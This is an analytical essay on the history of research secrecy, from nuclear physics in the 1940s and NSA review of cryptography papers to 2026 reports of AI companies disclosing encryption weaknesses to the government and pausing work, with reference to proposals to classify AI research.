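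Szilard had already started with his own work, asking the *Physical Review* in February 1940 to delay his long paper on the design of a nuclear reactor. He persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to withhold a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. When he asked Fermi to suppress a measurement of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, Fermi "really lost his temper", but Pegram sided with Szilard this time and Fermi complied. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper predicting that reactors could produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium.

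Relying on individuals to withhold their results had two weaknesses. First, other people were finding the same things. By February 1940 groups in France, Germany and the Soviet Union had independently reached the main conclusion of Szilard's paper, that a reactor could work if someone found a suitable material to slow the neutrons. Second, authors failed to recognise which results were sensitive. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley reporting the first step in the process that Turner had described. McMillan and Abelson were studying new elements and had not seen the connection with bombs.

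Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Their protests helped Gregory Breit, a Wisconsin physicist who had talked at length with Szilard about secrecy. Breit had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, and at a meeting of its research council he proposed censoring publications. Smyth dates the proposal to April 1940 and Weart to about the start of June. The council set up a committee to cover all fields of military interest and made Breit chairman of its uranium subcommittee. He immediately wrote to journal editors on his own initiative.

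Editors sent papers they were unsure about to the committee. Breit circulated each one among his subcommittee, which included Pegram, Harold Urey and Eugene Wigner, and told the editor its decision. The subcommittee let harmless papers through. It sent sensitive ones only to a limited number of researchers and promised to publish them eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Smyth called the arrangement "very successful" and stressed that it was purely voluntary.

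Like Szilard's plan, Breit's protected authors' priority, but it did not require every author to recognise a danger. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through the *Physical Review*, so a few cooperating editors could cover the whole country. France was collapsing, and Britain and Germany already kept their own work secret, so an American who stayed silent had much less reason to fear that a rival would publish first. The war had also changed opinions. Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier. Before long, most of the physicists who might have written papers for the committee to review had joined war projects, and it had almost nothing left to do.

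AI developers publish on their own websites, so no journal editor could enforce a plan like Breit's among them.

### The graphite measurement

Fermi's carbon measurement is the standard evidence that the physicists' silence mattered. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, was a convenient candidate, while the alternative, heavy water, was very scarce. In the usual account, Fermi found that carbon absorbs few neutrons and did not publish the result. The German physicist Walther Bothe then measured the absorption incorrectly in January 1941. His colleagues had no American figure to check his against, so they turned to heavy water and never got enough. Weart gives this account, as does Quist in *Security Classification of Information*.

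Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reject the central part of this account. They translated the German reports and recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data. Physicists express neutron absorption in millibarns, and a lower number is better for a reactor. Bothe measured 9.2 for the best German industrial graphite. The corrected value is 7.7, just below the limit of 7.8 that a German colleague had calculated for a working reactor. The American graphites, corrected in the same way, range from 4.1 to 5.5.

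The German graphite was worse because it contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist at Göttingen, found the boron within months of Bothe's experiment. When the German army reviewed the uranium programme in February 1942, it knew about the impurity but judged purer carbon practically impossible to make. Imports of American petroleum coke, the best raw material, had stopped in January 1940, and the steel industry was already short of coke. Park and colleagues conclude that Germany gave up graphite because of these shortages rather than Bothe's mistake.

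They do not discuss what would have happened if Fermi had published. The Germans would have learned little from his figure of 3.0 millibarns for pure carbon, since Werner Heisenberg had predicted the same value in 1939. It might have encouraged them to look for purer graphite in 1940, before the army lost interest, but they would still have lacked the coke. The figure might have been more useful to the Soviets and the British. Weart notes that Soviet scientists at first did not seriously consider carbon and that the British thought it an unlikely choice.

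Szilard could not have known any of this, and withholding the figure did little harm. Still, the case is weak evidence that secrecy decided the race, though writers on AI, including Ord, cite it as a success.

### What Soviet readers inferred

Soviet observers began to notice the American silence in 1940. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young physicist serving in the Red Army, searched foreign journals for work on fission. He had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously, so he knew how active the field had been. According to the Linda Hall Library, he found that nobody in England, the United States or Germany had published on the subject for two years. He wrote to Stalin that both sides must be working on a bomb and that the Soviet Union needed its own programme.

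Flyorov was right, but published papers had already led another Soviet scientist to a similar conclusion. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) urged military work on atomic energy in February 1941, citing many recent papers, most of them from abroad. Spies also supplied more direct evidence than missing articles could. Soon after the German invasion of June 1941, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*, intelligence reports about British and American efforts increased the Kremlin's interest. The archive that holds a letter from Kurchatov, the physicist who directed the Soviet project, credits both the scientists and the spies with prompting Stalin's first small programme in late 1942 and early 1943.

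The missing papers therefore revealed that a programme existed, but they probably did not determine the Soviet response. Breit's committee could have made the gap less obvious only by allowing more papers to be published, each of which would have carried its own risk.

### Compartmentalisation in the Manhattan Project

Physicists also helped to design the stricter secrecy that followed, as Wellerstein describes in *The legacy of nuclear secrecy in the United States*. In June 1940 President Roosevelt approved the National Defense Research Committee, a body of mostly civilian scientists and administrators set up to help the armed forces develop weapons. Many officers doubted that professors could keep secrets. To reassure them, the committee adopted compartmentalisation, giving each worker only the information their task required.

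Quist points out that people usually blame this rule on the military. The committee's secretary later thought such rigid compartments were unnecessary, though he believed they had made the armed services more willing to share secrets at the start.

The army took over the bomb project in 1942, and General Leslie Groves strictly enforced the rule that workers could have only the information their jobs required. Los Alamos and the Chicago reactor laboratory needed elaborate protocols even to exchange results. Groves was strict partly because he feared that Congress would cut off the project's enormous budget if it found out about it. Quist adds that the rule may also have kept scientists from pursuing interesting problems outside their assigned work.

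The rule significantly delayed the work in at least one case. Workers who do not know what a material is for may also not know how it becomes dangerous, and Quist also reports an allegation that the rule nearly caused an accidental chain reaction at a uranium plant in Oak Ridge.

Compartmentalisation did hide the project from most of the American government. Before Hiroshima, few people even at the highest levels knew its purpose.

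### The Smyth Report as a boundary

Groves used the Smyth Report to set a limit on what could be disclosed, and tens of thousands of former employees had to keep to it while journalists were asking questions. He worried that uncontrolled disclosures might "start a scientific battle which would end up in congress". The report's defenders also argued that citizens of a democracy ought to know about such a weapon, and that the Soviet Union could easily learn most of the contents by other means.

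Groves guarded the most advanced technical details, but his critics thought that an outline of the whole programme would save a rival more time. The historian Michael Gordin mostly agrees with the critics. Soviet managers used the report as a guide to separating isotopes, a checklist of problems and a textbook for thousands of newly drafted engineers. Groves did not know that Soviet spies were collecting many of the details he had left out.

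A clear boundary also makes secrecy rules easier to follow and enforce. AI companies could set one by agreeing on what departing employees may discuss, though the Smyth Report shows that an overview that seems safe to publish may still be valuable to a competitor.

### How much time secrecy bought

Soviet agents took roughly 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project, although fewer than one employee in a thousand was a spy. The most important spies were Klaus Fuchs, a theoretical physicist and communist refugee from Germany, and Ted Hall, who was 19 when he volunteered. In October 1944, Merkulov assured his superior, Beria, that Soviet state security was still gathering more detailed information on uranium work abroad (*Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria*, 1944).

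Compartments limited what most workers could betray, but some scientists needed to understand the central problems, and Fuchs and Hall were among them. The FBI and army intelligence also split responsibility for catching spies and were hostile to each other. Groves said after the war that his security staff had concentrated on leaks and indiscretions rather than disloyalty.

The historian David Holloway estimates that without spies the Soviet Union would have built its first bomb in 1951 or 1952 rather than 1949. This implies that espionage saved two to three years, more than the common estimate of one to two. Gordin doubts that spying saved any time, because Soviet scientists spent so much effort checking the stolen material, but he accepts that it spared them much uncertainty. Two spies had independently supplied the same bomb design, which helped convince the Soviet leaders that the design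 was not an American trick.

These estimates measure only how much time the leaks saved the Soviet Union. If Holloway is right, perfect secrecy would have extended the Americans' four-year lead to six or seven years. But the Soviet shortage of uranium and the German invasion also contributed to that lead, and nobody knows how much sooner the Soviet bomb would have come if the Americans had published everything. Even a short delay can matter. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, partly because he expected the Soviet bomb to deter the United States.

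Against this record, Ord's estimate that a similarly guarded AI company would lose its key ideas within two months to two years looks reasonable.

### Restricted Data

After the war Congress had to decide how much of nuclear science to release. The first draft of the Atomic Energy Act, which Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945, left basic research free and restricted only related technical information, but legislators found the two hard to separate. In early 1946 news broke of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada, and opinion in Congress shifted toward tighter secrecy.

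The Act that became law on 1 August 1946 created a category called Restricted Data. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power. Access required a security clearance. The US Office of Nuclear and National Security Information dates the split between America's two classification systems to this Act.

Ordinary information remains open until an official classifies it, the principle that NSDD-189 later applied to university research. Restricted Data, by contrast, is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, until officials decide to release it. Lawyers and officials call such information "born classified" or "born secret". The rule applies even to private citizens who have never seen a government document. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, designed an atomic bomb on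 paper using only public information, and the government classified his work.

According to Quist, officials gave little thought to the principles behind this system during the war and began to consider them seriously only when they had to decide what to declassify. In a 1948 book, J. R. Newman and B. S. Miller mocked the Act by comparing it to a tribe's efforts to guard a magical image of its war god.

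A new Atomic Energy Act in 1954 loosened the system so that industry could build nuclear power stations. It gave companies access to nuclear research and let officials release data once publication no longer posed an "undue risk". But it kept the rule of secrecy from birth, added weapon design to the definition of Restricted Data, and created a second category, later called Formerly Restricted Data. Anyone who discloses Restricted Data intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe it will be used that way, can go to prison. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop someone about to disclose it.

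### United States v. The Progressive

The government used that last power in 1979. Howard Morland had written an article on the hydrogen bomb for the magazine *The Progressive*, drawing on public sources and interviews with scientists and Department of Energy employees. The government conceded that the scientific information was already public but argued that nobody had disclosed certain concepts together before.

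A court order that forbids publication in advance is a prior restraint, and American courts presume it unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. An influential opinion in that case required proof that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Judge Robert Warren decided that the hydrogen bomb was different, because a nuclear war could end both life and free speech. With some apprehension, he granted a preliminary injunction.

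Zhang and Henderson note in *AI “Born Secret”?* that he gave little weight to the magazine's intentions. Once the government had shown that the article could do harm, he seems to have assumed that the publisher had reason to expect it.

While the case continued, another newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter containing similar information. The injunction could no longer keep the information secret, so the government dropped the case. The lawsuit had already drawn attention to Morland's article by suggesting that he had got something important right. No higher court has ruled on whether Congress may make privately produced ideas secret from birth, and Warren's decision does not bind other courts, so the law remains in force but largely untested.

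The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) covered Restricted Data along with patent secrecy orders and controls on cryptography.

### Proposals to make AI research secret

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in the essay series Situational Awareness that American AI companies were failing to protect secrets of national importance. He wanted to protect the weights of future models, but thought that research ideas needed protection even sooner, because stealing them might help a rival as much as having a computing cluster ten times larger. His remedies included data centres cut off from outside networks, security clearances, constant monitoring of staff, secure rooms for research and strict limits on who knows what. He believed that only a government could protect these secrets from a determined state.

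Companies object that such measures slow research. Aschenbrenner replied that the country would do better to move at 90% of its speed and keep its secrets than to move at full speed and have no lead. He describes the conflict between a company's interest and the nation's fairly, but he assumes that the measures work. Los Alamos had clearances, compartments and an isolated site, and spies still took its most important ideas. The measures should work better for model weights, because a company can monitor and block attempts to copy very large files. Aschenbrenner also said that Bothe's error and Fermi's silence had "doomed" the German bomb, the claim that Park and colleagues reject.

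Zhang and Henderson argue that the Atomic Energy Act may already apply to AI. A model that explains how to build a nuclear weapon may be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled the explanation from public sources, as Morland did. If a company keeps the model's weights private and can filter its answers, perhaps only the answers count as Restricted Data, but if anyone can download the weights and extract the information, the weights may be "born secret" too. A developer that has publicly warned of nuclear risks might find it hard to deny that it had reason to expect harm. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and give developers guidance. They also wonder whether restricting information is still the right tool if ordinary people can use a model to reconstruct the secrets.

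Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine a much broader scheme, under which officials could classify dangerous AI research itself, including work by private companies. The Atomic Energy Act is the precedent, but it gives no authority over AI research in general. Congress would have to pass a new law, because courts now require clear authorisation before an agency decides such an important question. The agency would also need exemptions from normal procedure, since getting approval to collect information from companies can by itself take up to 208 days.

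Free speech is the harder obstacle. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect academic AI research strongly and commercial research perhaps less so. It probably covers training algorithms, which people write, read and discuss, but not weights, which serve as instructions to a machine. Marking a paper as secret would not by itself be a prior restraint, but if the government sought a court order to stop its publication, it would have to meet the standard from the Pentagon Papers case. Judge Warren could point to a weapon whose effects everyone knew, whereas Mark and Scher doubt that predictions about a future superintelligence would satisfy a court without hard evidence.

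Evidence of present dangers has grown since they wrote, most clearly for cyberattacks. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos because of what it could do in that area. But this evidence is a stronger reason to limit a particular model than to ban publication of the research behind it. People can also patch many of the flaws that such a model finds, so the damage is harder to call irreparable.

Mark and Scher think the government could more easily require companies to get a licence before releasing a dangerous model. Courts accept some licensing schemes that affect speech if the standards are clear, decisions are prompt, applicants can appeal to a judge and the government has to justify a refusal. Licensing would also avoid the problem that defeated McMahon's first draft, because officials would not have to separate dangerous AI research from the rest of computer science. But it would not stop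 researchers from sharing the ideas that make the next model possible.

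## Review of cryptography papers by the National Security Agency, 1977 to 2026

In the late 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA) wanted Congress to pass a law for cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, similar to the Atomic Energy Act for nuclear weapons. Congress would not, so the agency instead asked researchers to submit their papers for prepublication review, in which an outside body examines a manuscript before it appears to see whether publication would do harm. The arrangement lasted about ten years. The agency faced a harder version of this problem in 2026, when AI companies told it that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet.

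### Why the agency wanted control and academics wanted openness

The NSA deciphers the communications of foreign governments and protects those of the United States. It had little competition at home until 1976, when Martin Hellman of Stanford University and his student Whitfield Diffie published a way for two people to agree on a secret key while someone else listens to everything they send. A key is the information that turns an encrypted message back into readable text. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), who interviewed Hellman and the NSA's director of the time, found in the agency's internal history that it had regarded the technique as classified, even though it accepted that Diffie and Hellman had seen no secret documents. The Atomic Energy Act treats a bomb design as secret no matter who thinks of it, and the agency was treating their idea in much the same way, but no such law existed for codes.

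*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), an appendix to the Corson panel's report, gives the agency's reasons for wanting to review papers. The NSA feared that foreign governments might adopt published methods it could not break, or learn from the papers that their existing codes were weak. Publication might also help someone break American codes. The danger to American codes would persist for decades because governments keep their coding machines that long. Some American equipment still in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and the agency was designing machines to last until 2030.

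In a 1977 memo to Stanford's lawyer, Hellman conceded that secrecy about codes had served the Allies well in the war. But businesses now kept and sent information electronically, and he argued that poor commercial encryption threatened the economy and people's privacy, calling it "an internal national security threat". Wallerstein similarly argues that foreign agents could cause economic chaos by tampering with electronic records, and that since encryption was one defence, too much secrecy about it could itself harm national security.

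Hellman had tried to avoid a quarrel by asking NSA staff which subjects he should stay away from. They would not tell him.

### The 1977 letter

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, wrote to the institute, which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. He warned that the institute and its authors might be breaking the laws on arms exports, atomic secrets and classified information. "These modern weapons technologies, uncontrollably disseminated, could have more than academic effect," he wrote. Meyer gave only his home address, but journalists at *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA.

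Vice Admiral Bobby Ray Inman became the NSA's director on the day Meyer wrote the letter. He denied that the agency had tried to suppress research and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, advised Hellman that publishing was legal. The rules on classified information did not seem to cover unclassified research on codes. The Arms Export Control Act might apply if a court accepted that giving a talk amounted to exporting a weapon, but the First Amendment's protection of free speech made such a prosecution doubtful. Hellman remembers Schwartz adding that Stanford would defend him if he were prosecuted, but could not serve a jail sentence in his place.

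Two of Hellman's doctoral students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present papers. Schwartz advised against it, because the university might find it harder to justify paying their legal bills and a long court case would hurt a student more than a tenured professor. Hellman presented their work at the symposium in October while the two students stood on the stage. The government took no action.

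Meyer's letter brought the research to the attention of the *New York Times* and *Science*. *Scientific American* had already described RSA, an encryption system that Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman had invented at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in August. The three offered a technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people asked for it.

### Secrecy orders on Davida and the Seattle inventors

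The government had firmer authority over inventors who wanted patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, officials can order an applicant to keep an invention secret. In October 1977 a foundation linked to the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied to patent an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the Patent Office wrote to Davida that he faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he disclosed its principles to anyone except federal agents. The letter included no justification, end date or information about how to appeal.

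Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler they planned to sell. Both orders drew widely reported protests. The government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' in October.

The Act reached only people who applied for patents. An academic who simply published an idea, as Hellman did, was outside it.

### The failed bill and the dispute over research grants

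Inman asked an NSA panel what to do about published cryptography, and it gave him three choices: do nothing, seek a new law, or seek voluntary cooperation from companies and universities. The panel thought the damage was already too serious to do nothing. According to the agency's history and Hellman's recollection, Inman first sought a law like the Atomic Energy Act. The bill was "dead on arrival", according to the history. Congress wanted to free American business from Pentagon restrictions on trade, and the Carter administration wanted looser military control over anything that affected academic freedom. Hellman doubted that a law would have worked anyway, because researchers who could not publish would give a hundred talks first.

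The NSA also tried to influence which research received money. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, had established in 1975 that no law gave the NSA sole authority to fund work on cryptography. In May 1977 two NSA representatives visited the NSF, and a programme officer agreed to send them cryptography proposals for comment, on the condition that the NSF would not accept an unexplained recommendation against funding.

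Reviewing proposals had a weakness, because neither the applicant nor the reviewer knows what the research will find. The NSA had approved an earlier funding application from Rivest, who used the money to develop RSA. According to the agency's history, the application was worded so generally that the NSA "did not spot the threat".

In July and August 1980 Inman wrote to the NSF about new proposals from Adleman and Rivest. The NSA had decided that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security, and it suggested that the two men apply to the NSA for support instead. Adleman protested because he feared that his work would be classified. The NSF gave him the grant in December, but with a new clause that required him to report any result that might need classification and to delay publication for up to 60 days while officials examined it.

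MIT, where Rivest worked, objected that the clause was contrary to its policy and unnecessary, because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA whenever it sent them to other experts for comment. The university and the foundation agreed on different wording, and Rivest received his grant in September 1981, more than a year after Inman's letters.

An executive order that President Reagan signed in April 1982 made grant holders the first to judge whether their results needed classification, and required them to protect any that they believed did. This rule works only if researchers can recognise a dangerous result, but in 1940 two Berkeley physicists published a step towards plutonium without seeing its connection with bombs.

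### The voluntary review of 1981

In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group with money from the NSF. Its nine members included the NSA's general counsel, university administrators, and mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies. They wanted to meet the agency's concerns without unduly hampering research or violating the First Amendment.

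The group first considered making authors submit every paper on cryptography to the NSA, and rejected the idea. Its members had neither sought nor received security clearances, so they could not properly assess how much secrecy was needed. They accepted the need for some restraint only as a working hypothesis. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily if they had a choice. The procedure they recommended, for a trial period, worked like this:

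1. The NSA consults the relevant technical societies, decides which areas of research to cover, and invites authors in those areas to take part.
2. An author who agrees sends a manuscript to the agency at the same time as to a journal.
3. The agency promptly returns the manuscript with any changes, deletions or delays it proposes, and explains them "to the extent feasible".
4. An author who disagrees can ask for a second review by a committee of five. The NSA's director appoints two members and the President's science adviser appoints three.
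5. The author and the journal decide what to publish. Neither has to take part, and neither has to follow the agency's advice or the committee's.

Submitting a paper to the agency and the journal at the same time meant that the agency's review need not delay harmless work. It also left the NSA with less control than Gregory Breit's committee had over wartime physics, because journal editors cooperated with Breit and held back the papers his subcommittee judged sensitive.

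By 1982 about 46 papers had gone through the procedure, a substantial number for a field that published fewer than 100 a year. The NSA judged that two had implications for national security, and in both cases everyone involved was satisfied with the solution. But authors chose whether to submit, so these figures don't show how often the agency would have objected to the papers it did not see. No author had yet tested the procedure by ignoring a serious warning.

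Davida, whose own invention the government had tried to keep secret, was the only member of the group to oppose the plan. In a minority report he argued against any restraint. He thought it was too difficult to separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. He also feared that voluntary review could be a first step towards compulsory review, and that the NSA could cite the group's report when it asked for more control.

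The NSA disliked the precedent and saw danger in reviewing a paper for security while a journal was already considering it for publication. Above all, it feared a "blockbuster", a paper reporting a breakthrough so radical that publishing it would seriously damage national security. The agency expected such a paper to become more likely as business took more interest in encryption and more researchers entered the field.

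The 46 papers reviewed were mostly harmless, so they offered little reassurance about how voluntary review would handle a major breakthrough. Such review is also weakest in that case, because a researcher who has made one has the most to gain from publishing. Steven Aftergood, an expert on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, told Corrigan-Gibbs that someone who has made a breakthrough wants people to know and is therefore "an interested party".

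Wallerstein warned that the procedure might not suit other sciences. The NSA had designed its request around a community of only a few dozen cryptography researchers, most of whom worked with one another. The agency used cryptography itself, so its staff could judge the papers, and problem papers were rare. The community later grew, and Inman recalled that the review "fell apart" after about a decade because of the explosion of uses for cryptography.

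### Control through money and standards

Corrigan-Gibbs argues that the NSA learned to rely on research funding and technical standards, which did not depend on authors' voluntary cooperation. Inman got the Office of Naval Research to commit to coordinating its grants with the NSA. Funding bodies often don't have to explain why they reject a proposal, so it is hard to measure how much research this prevented.

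The agency had already influenced the Data Encryption Standard, a government-approved system that banks and other businesses used. Critics accused it of weakening the standard, and in 1979 Inman called the charge "totally false". Documents released much later show that the NSA had tried to persuade IBM, which designed the system, to shorten its key from 64 bits to 48. They compromised on 56. Removing a bit halves the number of possible keys, so the final version had 1/256 as many as IBM's original. Corrigan-Gibbs calls Inman's denial misleading, if not incorrect.

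Inman now says the NSA wanted encryption strong enough to protect people and companies from competitors, but not from a country determined to break it. This was a conflict of interest, because the agency advising on the strength of a public standard also wanted to be able to read messages that used it.

### Inman's and Hellman's second thoughts

By 2014 both men had changed their views, though neither had fully adopted the other's. Inman said that less foreign traffic had been encrypted than he had expected, and that the harm to intelligence was smaller than he had feared. If he faced the decision again, he said, he would ask how quickly the researchers could provide systems to protect businesses' information as well as the government's. He was thinking of the theft of designs for the F-35, an American fighter jet, which he blamed on weak security outside government.

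Inman's experience is only limited evidence that publication was harmless. He attributed the mild consequences to the fact that hardly anyone outside governments wanted encryption at first, and Hellman added that people who use strong encryption often make mistakes. If foreign governments had adopted the published methods quickly and competently, the harm the agency forecast might have occurred.

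Hellman came to question how he had made his choice. During the controversy he had set aside the question of what was right, because he thought he would "never have more of an impact on society". Years later he watched a documentary in which Manhattan Project scientists explained why they had kept working on the bomb after Germany's defeat. He thought they had decided what they wanted to do and then looked for reasons, and he realized he had done the same. He said that he would still have done most of what he did, but that his discovery could have been as bad as nuclear weapons.

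### What AI companies found in 2026

In the 1990s the US government tried to control the use and export of many advanced encryption programs, but ultimately failed. The dispute resumed in the summer of 2026, with AI companies instead of professors. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The talks stayed secret for months.

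Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA and two other federal offices publicly announced on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Officials did not identify the systems, but said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand future quantum computers that could solve some of the mathematical problems on which present encryption depends. Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, reports that eight companies, including Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and the three AI developers, supported the call the same day.

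On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some encryption while testing unreleased models, and had promptly reported them to the government. The companies repeated that there was no immediate threat and that the US government's post-quantum standards were unaffected. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They were also strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

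Separate research made these events harder to follow. A few days before the government's announcement, Anthropic had published papers on possible weaknesses in lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards. It had first shown them to outside cryptographers and the government. Anthropic said the results did not affect current security in practice but lowered its long-term confidence in one kind of lattice. The joint statement described the undisclosed weaknesses as unrelated to those papers.

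The lack of detail led people to speculate. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes how this speculation grew more dire online, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Some people who knew more added to the speculation. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who wrote that his company had been briefed on "a big deal" but could not yet give all the details.

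The warning was an information hazard because rivals could learn from it that there was a weakness and that AI could find it. But operators seldom replace working encryption without a reason, so the government had to reveal that a weakness existed to get them to hurry. It withheld the information that would have helped an attacker most.

### Who reported a pause

Journalists reported that companies had stopped research, which none of the official announcements mentioned. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) gives the order of the journalists' reports. The fullest is a Reuters story of 6 December, available from Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The accounts differ on who stopped research and why.

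| Date in 2026 | Account from | On a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November | The Information, as described by Reuters | OpenAI had recently paused work on potential breakthroughs in cryptography |
| 3 December | The New York Times, as described by Reuters | OpenAI and Anthropic had paused at the NSA's request |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | Announced no pause; described restricted access and stronger safeguards |
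| 6 December | VandeHei, for Axios | The Trump administration asked the companies to pause; unclear whether all did |
| 6 December | Reuters, from two unnamed people | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request |

Reuters' sources said Google's work had nearly stopped in November, and one said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters, and OpenAI referred it to the joint statement.

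These accounts can all be true, because companies that decline to give dates may also decline to mention a pause. The government's request is fairly well supported, since several news organisations reported it independently. How completely each company complied is less certain. In the joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote in the present tense that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, and justified this as a way to give defenders time. They may have continued some testing while stopping the search for new weaknesses.

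### Clearances and a first look

Reuters also reported that the NSA was considering rules that appeared to be permanent. These might require employees of AI companies to hold government security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, give the agency a first look at any significant finding in AI-assisted code-breaking, and make companies limit how far their customers can use models to search for weaknesses in encryption. The NSA had shared the proposals with the companies, but Reuters could not establish whether they would become formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply.

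In a podcast broadcast the same day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how such work is done and "who sees what when". He described encryption as a somewhat special case, so his remarks don't amount to support for government control of AI research in general.

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, opposed slowing legitimate research, arguing that this would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI cited the article in which she made this argument in their statement. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign AI companies would freely do the work that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption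 Research*, adds that limits on finding weaknesses could leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed.

Goldwasser and Soghoian are surely right that a pause in America cannot stop research elsewhere. But VandeHei reports that intelligence officials also feared China might steal the American work. Spies cannot steal a discovery that a company has not made, so a pause could delay a rival that would otherwise have relied on theft, even if it did not slow the rival's own research.

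The usefulness of that delay depends on how long the repair takes. Anthropic and OpenAI planned to move their systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order giving federal agencies until 2030 and 2031 to convert their most important systems, and until 2035 to finish. One of Reuters' sources said that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, and that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. The general gap between models is a poor guide to when someone will find a particular weakness, but a lead of a few months would be too short to complete a repair that takes years.

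Some of the damage cannot be repaired, because new encryption cannot protect a message that someone has already copied. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. Secrecy can only postpone the day they succeed, which still helps if the contents are out of date by then.

The best argument against a long pause is that if American companies stop testing the replacement systems, defenders may learn of a flaw in the new encryption only after they have installed it. Cryptographers come to trust a method after many people have tried and failed to break it, and operators worldwide are being told to adopt post-quantum methods quickly. Anthropic's lattice papers are an example of the testing those methods need. A narrower restriction could keep findings about present systems secret while allowing companies to test the new ones, though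 researchers may find it hard to separate the two kinds of work. Davida raised much the same difficulty about separating basic from applied research.

### How 2026 differs from 1981

Hellman wanted to publish a way to protect messages. The NSA objected mainly because it would make other people's messages harder to read, and Hellman now looks right partly because everyone depends on such protection. The undisclosed findings of 2026 are weaknesses. The companies did not ask to publish them and told the government and some defenders first, much as Anthropic had done with software flaws. Hellman's success therefore gives little support to publishing the new findings. It better supports letting people outside government work on encryption at all, which the proposed clearances would restrict. The 1981 review applied to finished papers and left researchers free to study what they liked.

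In 1982 the NSA had to persuade a few dozen academics, one manuscript at a time. In 2026 it could reach most of the leading American work through three companies, so a quiet request was enough to halt much of it. But those companies sell their models to the public, and a customer with a capable model can look for weaknesses too. The proposed limits on customers are meant to address this, but they would not bind developers abroad.

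Foreign competition was a smaller obstacle in 1981. The NSA was worried about what foreign governments would learn from American papers, while critics of the 2026 proposals worry about what foreign companies will discover for themselves. The proposed rules could also hurt cooperation among allies and colleagues. American AI companies employ experts from many countries and would have to seek exemptions for them or reserve important research for Americans. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers might be forbidden to see their own work once the government had classified it.

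The legal position is uncertain in both cases. In the 1970s, the NSA had export rules that might not cover speech, secrecy orders that applied only to patents, and some influence over grants. Frontier developers fund their own research, so the government cannot influence them through grant conditions, and they can avoid patents by keeping their methods as trade secrets. Nobody has reported a legal order behind the 2026 pause. The companies may have complied because they agreed with the request, or because they want good relations with an agency that also examines their unreleased models. If they refused, officials would need authority from an existing law or a new one from Congress. A rule preventing publication would again raise the First Amendment problem Schwartz identified in 1977.

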